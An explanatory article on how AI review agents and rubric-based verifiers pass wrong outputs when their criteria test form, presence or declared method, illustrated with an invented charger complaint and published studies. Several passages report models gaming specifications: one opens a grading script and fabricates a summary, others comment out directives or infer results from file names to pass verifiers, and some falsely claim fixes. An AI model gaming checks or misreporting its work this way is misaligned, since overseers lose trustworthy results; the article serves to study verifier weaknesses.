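# How AI review agents pass wrong classifications when their checking criteria are poorly specified

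## What is a review agent, and when are its criteria misspecified?

A review agent is an AI model that checks another model's work against written criteria and passes or rejects it. Review agents are commonly used to check how items are sorted, such as customer complaints into departments or documents into levels of confidentiality. One model, the classifier, assigns each item to a category. A second model, the reviewer, checks that category against the criteria and returns a verdict. Items that pass go to whoever acts on them, and items that fail go back to the classifier or to a person. The audit is the whole review step, which consists of the reviewer, its criteria, the evidence it sees and the rule that turns its findings into a verdict.

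The full set of criteria is called a rubric. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the reviewer marks each criterion as met or unmet. Some rubrics also weight each criterion, so the result is a score with a pass mark. Researchers often call the reviewer a judge or a verifier. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a very simple setup, in which one model solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A second model saw each problem and solution, but not the reference answer, and replied ACCEPT or REJECT with a critique.

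A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong output that the reviewer passes, and a false reject is a correct output that it turns down. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A low rate for one does not imply a low rate for the other. The weakest reviewer in Tanveer's pilot rejected none of the 52 correct solutions, but it also rejected only 2 of the 48 wrong ones. Final accuracy was 52%, the same as without review, although the pipeline processed about twice as much text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers in model training, finds that model-based verifiers tend to lean towards accepting, though some lean towards rejecting.

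Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, print the instructions for a classifier and reviewer that they built for a simulated company. The classifier plays a data protection officer who files business documents under a hierarchy of sensitivity labels. The reviewer, a "Classification Review Agent", is meant to make each label accurate, precise and appropriate to its context. But its instructions tell it to check whether a label is "broadly reflective" of the document, keep any label that is "generally acceptable, even if not perfect", and change as little as possible. A document filed one branch away from its proper place could pass this review. In a related procedure, a model assigns a top-level category and then reviews its own answer twice, and the label stands only if it never changes. This tests consistency, so a model that misreads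 a document the same way three times will pass. Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare the output of six models and did not measure how many wrong labels these checks let through, so the prompts illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### An output that meets every criterion

In an invented example, a customer writes that a phone charger "scorched the table and I want my money back". The company's categories include "billing" and "safety incident". The complaint is a safety incident because a charger that burns a table may burn down a house, and that label would send it to people who examine the product. The classifier labels it "billing" instead. The reviewer then applies four criteria.

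| Criterion | What the classifier supplied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The label is on the permitted list | "billing" | met |
| The explanation quotes the complaint | "I want my money back" | met |
| The output cites a rule | "Refund requests go to billing" | met |
| The output gives a confidence | 0.92 | met |

The reviewer passes the output. Its four findings are all correct: "billing" is on the list, the customer wrote those words, the rule exists, and the number is there. The customer gets a refund, and the charger stays on sale.

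Criteria are misspecified when an output can meet them without having the property the audit is meant to ensure. Here that property is a correct label, and none of the four criteria requires it. The label could be "billing", "safety incident" or "delivery" and still pass, as long as the classifier found a phrase to quote and a rule to cite. These criteria test only the form of the answer. Criteria that test its substance can also be misspecified if they omit the condition that decides the case.

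Measurements also show that AI output can have the correct form without being correct. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) cites audits of AI-written code in which outputs often followed the required format, but following it only weakly predicted whether the code worked. Programmers can test code by running it, whereas a complaints department can check a classification independently only if someone rereads the complaint.

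### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

AI researchers call the general problem specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its best-known example is a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot arm. The designers wanted the arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block.

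Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which did what was rewarded. A fuller specification would also have required the top face of the red block to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They note that it is "easy to miss one of these criteria". The designers of the complaint rubric made a similar omission. They listed things that accompany a well-made classification but didn't require the classification itself to be well made.

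A related idea from economics dates to 1975, when Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the target is a training reward and a model learns to raise it without doing the task, researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an exact test for the underlying fault: a reward is misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. The complaint rubric fails this test because it gives the wrong label full marks, and it would rank a correct "safety incident" label with no rule cited below the wrong "billing" label with one.

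None of this requires intent on the agent's part. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it, whatever the model intended. Some models do appear to exploit a weak check knowingly. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to complete a set of data-entry tasks, one of which was an empty file. The prompt warned that the grading code would only loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading script, saw that only the format counted, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model in the study gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

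The classifier in the charger case need not do anything of the kind, or even have information about the reviewer. Its instructions call for a quotation, a rule and a confidence, so it attaches all three to every label, including the wrong ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest, the "regressional" one, requires only a less than perfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. The paper's example is picking basketball players by height alone, which can select tall people who play badly even though nobody is trying to deceive the coach. Strictly, Goodhart's law is about what happens when someone optimizes for the measure. That pressure widens the gap between the criteria and the correct label, but the gap exists before any pressure is applied.

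### How much a pass is worth

The people who use an audited classification want to know one number: of the items that passed, how many are wrong? Let e be the classifier's error rate, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. Wrong items that pass make up a share e·a of everything, and correct items that pass make up a share (1−e)(1−r). By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong | passed) = e·a / (e·a + (1−e)(1−r))

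Suppose the company receives 1,000 complaints and the classifier gets 15% of them wrong, so e = 0.15. Suppose also that a = 0.90 and r = 0.02. These values are illustrative, but they fit a rubric that tests form. The reviewer catches a wrong label only when the form is also wrong, for example because the classifier invented a category or left out the quotation, and it rejects a few correct labels for the same reasons.

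| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Correct label | 833 | 17 | 850 |
| Total | 968 | 32 | 1,000 |

The audit passes 968 items, of which 135, or 13.9%, are wrong. Without the audit, 15% would be wrong, so review lowers the error rate by about one percentage point. More than half of the labels it rejects are correct.

Yet the reviewer can appear accurate. It passed 833 correct labels and rejected 15 wrong ones, so 84.8% of its verdicts were right, although it caught only 10% of the errors. A reviewer that approved everything unread would have scored 85%. Real data show the same effect. Dücker and colleagues asked investment bankers to judge whether AI agents' work met 2,464 criteria, and the bankers found 66.3% of them met. A verifier that always answers "met" is therefore 66.3% accurate on that set without finding a single failure.

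In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend a measure that does not depend on how rare errors are. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and the share of correct outputs that it passes. For the complaint audit it is (0.10 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.54, while random guessing would score 0.5. An equivalent quantity, Youden's J, is the sum of the same two shares minus one, here 0.08. In terms of the formula, J equals 1 − a − r, and review lowers the error rate among passed items only if J is above zero.

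J is also the factor by which an imperfect judge shrinks real differences, as Collot and colleagues show. If the complaint classifier's error rate rose from 15% to 25%, rejections per 1,000 items would rise only from 32 to 40. A manager watching the rejection rate would see almost no change, while the number of wrong labels getting through would rise from 135 to 225.

Balanced accuracy is also limited, because it gives equal weight to both kinds of error. A missed fire hazard does more harm than a complaint sent back for a second look, so a company may sensibly prefer a reviewer with lower balanced accuracy but fewer false accepts. Dücker and colleagues found that a summary score can hide this tradeoff. When they replaced the model behind their verifier, Gandalf, the change in its overall score was too small to distinguish from noise. But the new version wrongly accepted about 92 fewer criteria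 per run and wrongly rejected 155 more. They suggest reporting the two errors separately.

The classifier's error rate matters as much as the reviewer does. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) placed a verifier at the end of simulated retail customer-service jobs. It rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones, a far better record than the invented complaint audit's. The share of all jobs that ended in a false accept fell from 57.2% to 21.0%. Even so, about four in ten of the results it accepted were invalid, because well over half of the jobs had gone wrong before the verifier saw them.

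### Three sources of false accepts

The rate a is a count of outcomes, and the same 0.90 can come from faulty criteria, from application errors or from missing evidence.

When the criteria are faulty, the reviewer applies the rubric correctly and still passes the wrong label, as in the charger case. A more capable reviewer would not have changed that result, because the four findings were already right. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for models in training, separating limitations in a rubric's design from failures of the verifier that applies it.

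An application error is a mistake in judging whether a stated criterion holds. Suppose the company adds a fifth criterion requiring the label "safety incident" on any complaint that reports burning, smoke or injury. The reviewer reads the charger complaint, focuses on the refund request and marks the criterion as met. The rubric is now sound on this point, so the reviewer is at fault. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports two main patterns from a manual review of leading models' mistakes. The models either treated partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion, which produces false accepts, or added requirements that the criterion did not contain, which produces false rejects.

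Many published figures for reviewer quality cover only application errors. In the study by Dücker and colleagues, bankers judged whether each criterion was met, and the verifier's score measures its agreement with them. Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly accepted about 14% of the criteria that the bankers found unmet. A verifier that made no such errors would still pass the charger complaint under the original four criteria.

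Missing evidence is another, separate problem. Even if the fifth criterion is in place and the reviewer is careful, the reviewer won't see the word "scorched" if the audit shows it only the label and the classifier's explanation, and the explanation quotes only the half of the sentence about money. Zhang and colleagues' retail verifier was similarly restricted. It saw at most the last eight messages of the conversation and had no access to the database in which the agent had made its changes, so it had to infer from the conversation whether the agent had done the job.

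The sources can also occur together, and fixing only one then leaves the label wrong. For example, if the company adds the fifth criterion but keeps showing the reviewer only the quotation about the refund, the charger complaint still goes to billing.

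## How can an output meet every criterion and still carry the wrong label?

The charger complaint passed because none of its four criteria depended on the label being right. Longer and more careful rubrics can also pass wrong labels. The deciding criterion may be missing or worded too loosely to exclude the error. A criterion may require only that something is present, or that the classifier reports following a method. If the verdict depends on a total score, points from other criteria can make up for a wrong label.

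Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave an early description of shallow checks in AI pipelines. They studied seven multi-agent AI systems with the help of six expert annotators and developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways that such systems fail. Three of the 14 concern verification: an agent stops before the task is complete (6.2% of the failures in 1,642 recorded runs), checks the result incompletely or not at all (8.2%), or checks it and wrongly approves it (9.1%). Some of the systems had a dedicated verifier, but it checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled or contained "TODO" comments. A chess program passed checks like these although the verifier never tested it against the rules of chess.

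Faulty checks are common in runs that fail, but they also occur in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to AI agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. A weak check does no harm when the work is already correct, which may be one reason weak checks remain in use.

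### The decisive criterion is missing

The charger complaint is a safety incident because the charger burned something, and no criterion in the original rubric mentions burning. More criteria about format would not help, and a criterion about substance may not either. Suppose the company adds "The label matches something the customer asks for or reports". The customer asks for a refund, so the label "billing" meets this criterion. The rubric would also have to state that a reported hazard takes priority over a refund request.

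The effect of a missing criterion is easiest to measure in software, where researchers can test each requirement separately. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from comments that maintainers of open-source projects made when reviewing proposed changes. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for data validation, added a feature by changing the format of a public interface. The feature worked, but the reviewer pointed out that the change would break other people's code and suggested adding a parameter instead.

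He and colleagues turned such requirements into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories. Each task has functional tests, which check whether a repair fixes the reported bug, and constraint tests, which check the extra requirement. In one task, a program silently accepts data types that it doesn't support. The repair has to make it raise an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. A repair that raises an error with a generic message fixes the bug but breaks the constraint. Every task comes with one reference repair that passes only the functional tests and another that passes both sets, which shows that the constraint is separate from the bug fix and can be met.

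Four models attempted every task twice, once with the constraint stated in the instructions and once without it.

| Model | Repairs that passed the functional tests, constraint stated | Of these, broke the constraint | Share that broke it when the instructions omitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 45.8% |
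| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 79.2% |
| All | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | 49.0% |

An audit with only the functional tests would have passed all 644 repairs, including the 221 that broke a requirement the agent had read. Stating the constraint raised the number of repairs that passed both sets of tests from 360 to 423, but it also reduced the share of underlying bugs each model fixed, by between 0.7 and 9.9 percentage points. Similarly, the complaints department can tell the classifier to look out for hazards, and the classifier will probably make fewer mistakes, but the audit still cannot catch the ones that remain.

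He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could fix the bug and still break the constraint, so the 34.3% is not an estimate of how often a missing criterion matters in ordinary work. The benchmark does show that the three stronger models did worst on constraints that required them to extend a fix beyond the reported case. Between 46.3% and 63.0% of their otherwise successful repairs satisfied those constraints, compared with 74.2% to 81.6% for constraints that required them to preserve the difference between a missing value and an empty one.

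### The criterion is too vague to exclude the error

The company might instead add the criterion "The label is appropriate to the complaint". The customer wants money back, so "billing" is appropriate in an ordinary sense. A reviewer that marks the criterion as met has not clearly made a mistake, because the wording allows that reading. The document reviewer in the simulated company was told to keep any "generally acceptable" label, and that instruction has the same weakness.

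*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this fault in RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail. The first is subjective language, where the rubric uses evaluative words without tying them to anything concrete. One of the paper's examples is a rubric that gives ten points for a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary. The second is ungrounded verification, where the criterion concerns a checkable fact but the rubric supplies nothing to check it against. The paper's example is a task to compute the totals of 30 invoices, with the criterion "Totals are correct" and no list of the correct totals.

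Ungrounded verification is the easier of the two to overlook in a classification audit, because the criterion "the label is correct" states exactly what the audit is meant to ensure. But a reviewer without an answer key, a mapping from cases to labels or a decision rule can only classify the complaint again from its own understanding. If it also treats a refund request as a billing matter, it will confirm the classifier's mistake.

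A criterion that bundles several conditions can also let a wrong label pass. Suppose a single criterion requires that the label "is on the permitted list, has a supporting quotation and reflects how serious the complaint is". The charger output meets the first two conditions and fails the third, but the reviewer has to return one finding for all three. It should mark the criterion as unmet. However, reviewers are known to treat partial evidence as full satisfaction, and here they could cite the two met conditions as grounds for a pass.

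### The criterion tests presence, not correctness

An output meets a presence criterion by including something, whether or not that thing is right. Three of the four complaint criteria are presence criteria: the quotation, the cited rule and the confidence. An output with the wrong label can usually meet them because a real complaint contains material that supports more than one label. For example, the customer did ask for money back, and refund requests do go to billing.

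A study of money laundering shows that checking whether required elements are present can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, had seven open-weight models classify bank transfers as illicit or benign from a text description of the surrounding network of accounts. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. They ran an automated check on the written reasoning in 1,000 of the outputs, 470 with a correct verdict and 530 with a wrong one. To pass, the reasoning had to name at least two types of network feature, two known laundering patterns and two types of supporting marker.

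Reasoning with all of those elements would look thorough to most readers. The check passed 84.5% of outputs with a correct verdict, but also 56.2% of those with a wrong one. In the notation used for the complaint audit, a is 0.562 and r is 0.155, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.28. That is better than the complaint rubric's 0.08, but 43% of the outputs that passed were still wrong, compared with 53% of the whole sample.

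Both percentages describe a sample that the researchers selected by outcome, so they are not the models' normal error rates. The sample also included 148 empty outputs, which were easy to reject. Of the 852 outputs that contained any text, 82% passed.

The prompts contained an unfilled placeholder where the identity of the transfer should have been, so the models had no clear indication of which transfer to judge. In about 9% of the benchmark's cases, the description of the network did not include that transfer. The models still wrote about features, patterns and markers in enough detail to pass most of the time. They may have copied the form of the reasoning from the 12 worked examples in the prompts, which included explanations that named laundering patterns.

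Presence criteria are a known weakness of rubrics that language models write. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic rubric-generation pipeline whose last stage removes criteria that an evasive or weak response could satisfy.

Programs that search for a piece of text can fail for the same reason. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to configure a Linux service to start only after a particular disk was available. The verifier searched the settings file for the required directive. The agent added the directive as a comment, which the operating system ignores, so the check passed but the service started as before.

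The example comes from an audit of 1,860 tasks in five benchmarks for command-line agents. Zeng and colleagues told three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to look for ways to pass each task's verifier without doing the task. The models could not see the verifier's code. They passed in 4,848 runs, and an AI judge classified three quarters of these as cheating. At least one model could cheat the verifier on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the figure was 47 of 89. The researchers manually inspected the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no false alarms.

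The models were told to cheat, so these rates measure how many verifiers an agent can get past, not how often agents cheat unprompted. They probably underestimate how many verifiers are weak, since a verifier counted as cheatable only if one of three models found a way past it.

### The criterion accepts a declared method

Companies often want evidence that a classifier has followed a procedure, so the complaints department might require that "the output confirms that the classifier checked the complaint against the safety rules". The classifier adds the sentence "Checked against the safety rules; none applies", and the reviewer finds the sentence and marks the criterion as met. But a language model can write that sentence without making any comparison, or after misreading the complaint.

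Several cheats in the audit by Zeng and colleagues were of this type. One task required an agent to capture an application's network traffic and report which addresses it contacted. The agent copied the addresses from the application's source code, and the verifier checked only the addresses in the report. Another task required a script that would read diagnostic data from disks and report their condition. The agent's script ignored the data and inferred each disk's condition from file names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". The reports matched what the verifier expected, but the script would be useless on a real server. A classifier that sends every complaint containing "money back" to billing would have a similar defect, and an audit that sampled only routine refund requests would not find it.

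Agents also make false declarations without being told to cheat. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten reports in which agents in an auditing system said they had fixed a fault in its code. For each report, the study looked for the named code and for the place where the program was supposed to call it. Four of the ten reports failed this test, and the most common reason was that the agent had named the wrong location for the fix. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they come from the part of a live system that was supposed to check other agents' work.

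*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a check as verification only if the agent obtains external evidence about its finished work, for example by running a test or inspecting the file it produced. A statement such as "looks correct" or a message that the task is complete doesn't count. Under this rule, the complaint classifier's sentence about the safety rules wouldn't count either, because it is a declaration rather than evidence that the classifier did the work.

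An agent can also skip a required step and still get the right result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline customer-service agent that received full marks on a benchmark because the final state of the database and its final message were both correct. A second tool, which checked the agent's procedure, gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent never confirmed that its changes had gone through. Skipping that step did no damage this time, and the benchmark could show this because it had the correct database for comparison. The complaints department has no such reference for a new complaint, so it has to rely on the declared method, and a false declaration does more damage there.

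### Credit elsewhere makes up for the wrong label

The faults described so far lie in individual criteria. The way the audit adds up the score can also let a wrong label pass, even when the rubric contains the right criterion and the reviewer applies it correctly.

Suppose the company expands its complaint rubric to ten equally weighted criteria and sets a pass mark of 80%. One of the ten is sound. It requires the label "safety incident" for any complaint that reports burning, smoke or injury. The reviewer reads the charger complaint, sees the word "scorched" and correctly marks this criterion as unmet. The output meets the other nine, so it scores 90% and passes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy that builds on MAST, includes a verification failure called "detection without consequence", a phrase that fits this outcome well.

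Aich and colleagues measure this risk with a quantity they call failure score retention (FSR). It is the largest share of the score that an output can keep after it fails exactly one core criterion and satisfies all the others. If every weight is positive, criterion i has weight w_i and all the weights add up to W, then

FSR = max over core criteria of (1 − w_i / W)

The maximum comes from failing the core criterion with the least weight, because that loses the fewest points. In the complaint rubric, each criterion has a tenth of the weight, so FSR is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An output with the wrong label can pass whenever its remaining score is at least the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80%, the criterion about hazards must therefore carry more than 20% of the total weight for failing it alone to put an output below the pass mark. If the other nine criteria have a weight of 1 each, its weight must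 be above 2.25.

Adding criteria to a rubric makes the problem worse. With four equal criteria, the same output would have scored 75% and failed. With five it would have scored exactly 80% and passed, and with twenty it would have scored 95%. So a company can weaken a working audit by adding checks on spelling and layout. A gate criterion prevents this because failing it rejects the output regardless of the total score.

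Unequal weights can make this worse. RIFT includes an example rubric for a memo that has to recommend whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives five points each for a correct file name, a particular error figure and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation could score 15 out of 16, or 94%.

To identify the core criteria in real rubrics, Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 simulate a panel of five experts for each task, and counted a criterion as core if more than half the panel judged it essential. Across 60 rubrics written by human experts, the mean FSR was 0.950, so an output could typically fail one essential criterion and lose only 5% of the score. Part of this may reflect the rubrics' length, since any rubric of twenty equally weighted criteria has an FSR of 0.95. A figure this high is dangerous only when the pass mark is 95%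 or lower, as most are.

They also checked whether the human experts had given more weight to the criteria that the panel considered more essential. They could test this on 48 of the rubrics, because the panel had rated all the criteria alike in the other 12. The mean rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.195. The correlation was negative for 10 rubrics, which tended to give more credit for requirements the panel considered less essential. But the panel was a language model, so a negative correlation shows only that it disagreed with the human author about what mattered, and in some of those cases the human may have been right.

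### The RIFT taxonomy

Aich and colleagues developed RIFT from 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. Three experts wrote open-ended critiques, GPT-5.2 proposed categories from these, and the experts revised the categories over several rounds until new rubrics revealed no new faults. The taxonomy divides the nine faults between reliability and content validity, two ideas from educational testing. Reliability is whether different reviewers, or the same reviewer on different occasions, would reach the same findings. Content validity is whether the criteria cover what the audit is supposed to measure.

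| Dimension | Failure mode | How it might look in the complaint rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective language | "The label is appropriate" |
| Reliability | Ungrounded verification | "The label is correct", with nothing to check it against |
| Reliability | Non-atomic criteria | One finding for "permitted, supported and suitably serious" |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | No mention of burning, smoke or injury |
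| Content validity | Rigid criteria | "The explanation contains the words 'safety risk'" |
| Content validity | Redundant criteria | Two criteria that both check for a quotation |
| Content validity | Hackability | "The output quotes the complaint at least three times" |
| Content validity | Misaligned criteria | "The label gets the customer the quickest refund" |
| Content validity | Miscalibrated weighting | One point for the label and five for the layout |

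A rigid criterion mainly causes false rejects rather than false accepts, because a correct "safety incident" label fails if the explanation doesn't use the required wording. Redundant criteria inflate the score of a wrong label, as when a second criterion about quotations gives it another point. A misaligned criterion can be worse than a missing one because it gives the classifier's mistake an advantage over the right answer.

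The original complaint rubric would score very well on reliability. Any competent reviewer would agree, today or tomorrow, that "billing" is on the permitted list and that the output includes a number for its confidence. If a company tested its audit by comparing two reviewers' findings, the reviewers would agree almost perfectly, and both would pass the charger complaint.

Aich and colleagues then tested whether each fault changes a rubric in a recognizable way. They took the 60 expert rubrics, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks, and introduced one type of fault at a time. For missing criteria, a program deleted some of the criteria. For seven other faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote, merged or duplicated criteria. To make a criterion hackable, for example, it replaced the real requirement with a keyword, a heading or a minimum length. This produced 720 corrupted variants.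 In 480 of them, half of the criteria were affected. The other 240 came from 15 of the tasks and had a quarter or three quarters of their criteria affected. The researchers tested the ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, separately on another 105 variants.

GPT-5.5 scored each rubric on 17 quality signals, such as how essential the simulated panel considered the criteria and how much they overlapped. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the fault from the change in these signals. It was right for 75.0% of the 480 variants, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It mostly confused similar faults, such as subjective language and ungrounded verification. With miscalibrated weighting included as a ninth option, its accuracy was 72.0%.

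For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the task and the rubric and named the fault correctly in 56.7% of cases. It failed to identify any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification, and it often mislabeled other faults as misalignment. But the probe had an advantage, because its input was the difference between each corrupted rubric and the clean original. Opus had only one rubric to work from and also had to recognize the 60 clean ones, of which it identified only 18%. A company checking an existing rubric also has no clean version to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that using the signals in practice would require norms from a large set of rubrics.

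Their results also show why reading criteria one at a time can miss a fault. Making criteria hackable caused the largest fall in how essential the panel considered them, so that fault was visible in the wording. When the researchers deleted criteria, the remaining ones still looked sound individually, and the main signs were a shorter list and less balanced coverage of the task. When they moved weight away from the core criteria, 16 of the 17 signals did not change, because the wording stayed the same. Merging criteria raised their average relevance, because a compound criterion touches on more of the task, even though it made the rubric harder to apply consistently.

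## What if the category definitions are unclear, or classifier and reviewer read them differently?

Companies and researchers usually define their categories in a codebook, a document with rules for which cases each category includes and excludes. Suppose the complaint codebook has the entries "Billing: the customer wants a refund or disputes a charge" and "Safety incident: the customer reports a dangerous product". The charger complaint fits both, and no rule gives one priority. The classifier chooses "billing". The reviewer consults the same codebook, sees that the customer wants a refund, and passes the label.

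*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes conceptualization errors, which come from an incomplete definition, from operationalization errors, which come from applying a complete definition wrongly. A reviewer with the same codebook as the classifier can catch operationalization errors but has no basis for noticing conceptualization errors.

Their main example is the word "protest", which four established codebooks define differently. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, sets no minimum and includes violent protests. The correct label for the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore depends on the codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper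 by the same researchers, also mentions a dataset on Pakistan that excludes all non-violent protests.

Human coders tend to expose gaps like these by asking questions, such as whether labor strikes count. Halterman and Keith warn that a language model can "fail silently" by returning a plausible label instead of a question.

The researchers used a simulation to show why a better model does not solve the problem. In the simulated data, peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent events strongly lowered it. The complete codebook excluded violent events, and the incomplete one did not mention them. A statistical method then corrected 10,000 noisy model labels using 1,000 expert labels. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were right on average, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates stayed biased no matter how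 accurate the model was, because the experts' labels had the same fault. The researchers built this fault into the data, so the simulation shows how the problem can arise but does not measure how often it occurs.

### Agreement can come from a shared error

The effect on an audit is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of wrong labels that the codebook itself supports, and let s be the share of the other wrong labels that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer follows the codebook, the false-accept rate is

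a = c + (1 − c)s

Suppose the classifier gets 150 of 1,000 complaints wrong, and 100 of those errors come from the missing rule about refunds and hazards. The reviewer passes all 100, misses 10 of the other 50 errors, and passes every correct label. Then a is 110/150, or 0.73, and the two models agree on 960 complaints, 110 of which are labeled wrong. A reviewer that never misread the codebook would still pass the 100 errors caused by the missing rule, so a cannot fall below 0.67. With that reviewer, agreement would drop from 96% to 95% because it would catch 10 more errors.

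Real models share errors in this way. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, had Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B classify news reports of political violence in Pakistan using the same codebook. Of the 50 reports that human coders had labeled as assassinations, Llama put 9 under "other" and Gemma put 14 there. Eight reports were in both groups, compared with the two or three expected if the errors had been independent. A Gemma reviewer would probably have confirmed most of Llama's mistakes, although some of the reports may have been hard to classify.

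A reviewer with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They gave Jev and three ordinary language models the same criteria for rating essays, dialogues and other texts, and compared the ratings with human ones. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

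One possible cause is that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Rao and Callison-Burch could not distinguish this from other explanations, such as similar training data. The raters also disagreed with each other on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. They also overlap more between accurate models, so replacing both the classifier and the reviewer with better models may leave them making the same mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges assessed legal reasoning about human-rights cases. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores followed their own pattern rather than the humans' consensus.

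An audit usually takes no action when the two models agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addresses this by pairing each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The complaints department could ask its reviewer, in separate requests, whether "billing" is correct for a complaint and whether "safety incident" is correct for the same complaint. If the reviewer says yes to both and the company allows only one label, the definitions probably overlap.

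### The codebook audit

Tai and Li developed a procedure for finding out why a model disagrees with human labels. It requires a codebook and two samples of human-labeled documents, one for diagnosis and a held-out one for testing the revised codebook. The model, prompt and settings stay the same, so any change in performance comes from the codebook.

1. Screen the categories. The model labels the first sample, and the researchers calculate each category's precision (how many of the documents given that label belong there) and recall (how many of the documents that belong there got the label). F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). A category needs attention if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and that gap is clearly not zero.
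2. Locate the errors. A table of human labels against model labels shows which categories the model confuses.
3. Attribute the errors. A researcher reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook and decides what caused each disagreement.
4. Revise the codebook. The researchers rewrite an entry only if the same fault in its wording explains most of the cases they read, and they make one revision at a time.
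5. Test the revisions. The model labels the held-out sample with the original codebook and with each revised version. The results do not lead to further edits.

The third step has four possible outcomes. The examples here come from the invented complaints department.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The codebook clearly supports the human label | Hazards take priority over refunds, but the model still chose "billing" |
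| Reference-label issue | The codebook clearly supports the model's label, or people labeled similar documents differently | Staff filed one scorched charger under "billing" and another under "safety incident" |
| Codebook defect | The wording is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but clarifying the existing meaning would settle the case | The definition covers all burning, but a note below it mentions only injuries |
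| Substantive issue | Only a new rule would settle the case | No entry covers a charger that gets hot without burning anything |

The researchers revise the codebook only to fix a codebook defect. They only record the other three, because rewriting the codebook to match mistaken or inconsistent labels would raise the F1 score without improving the definitions.

### What the audit found in two published codebooks

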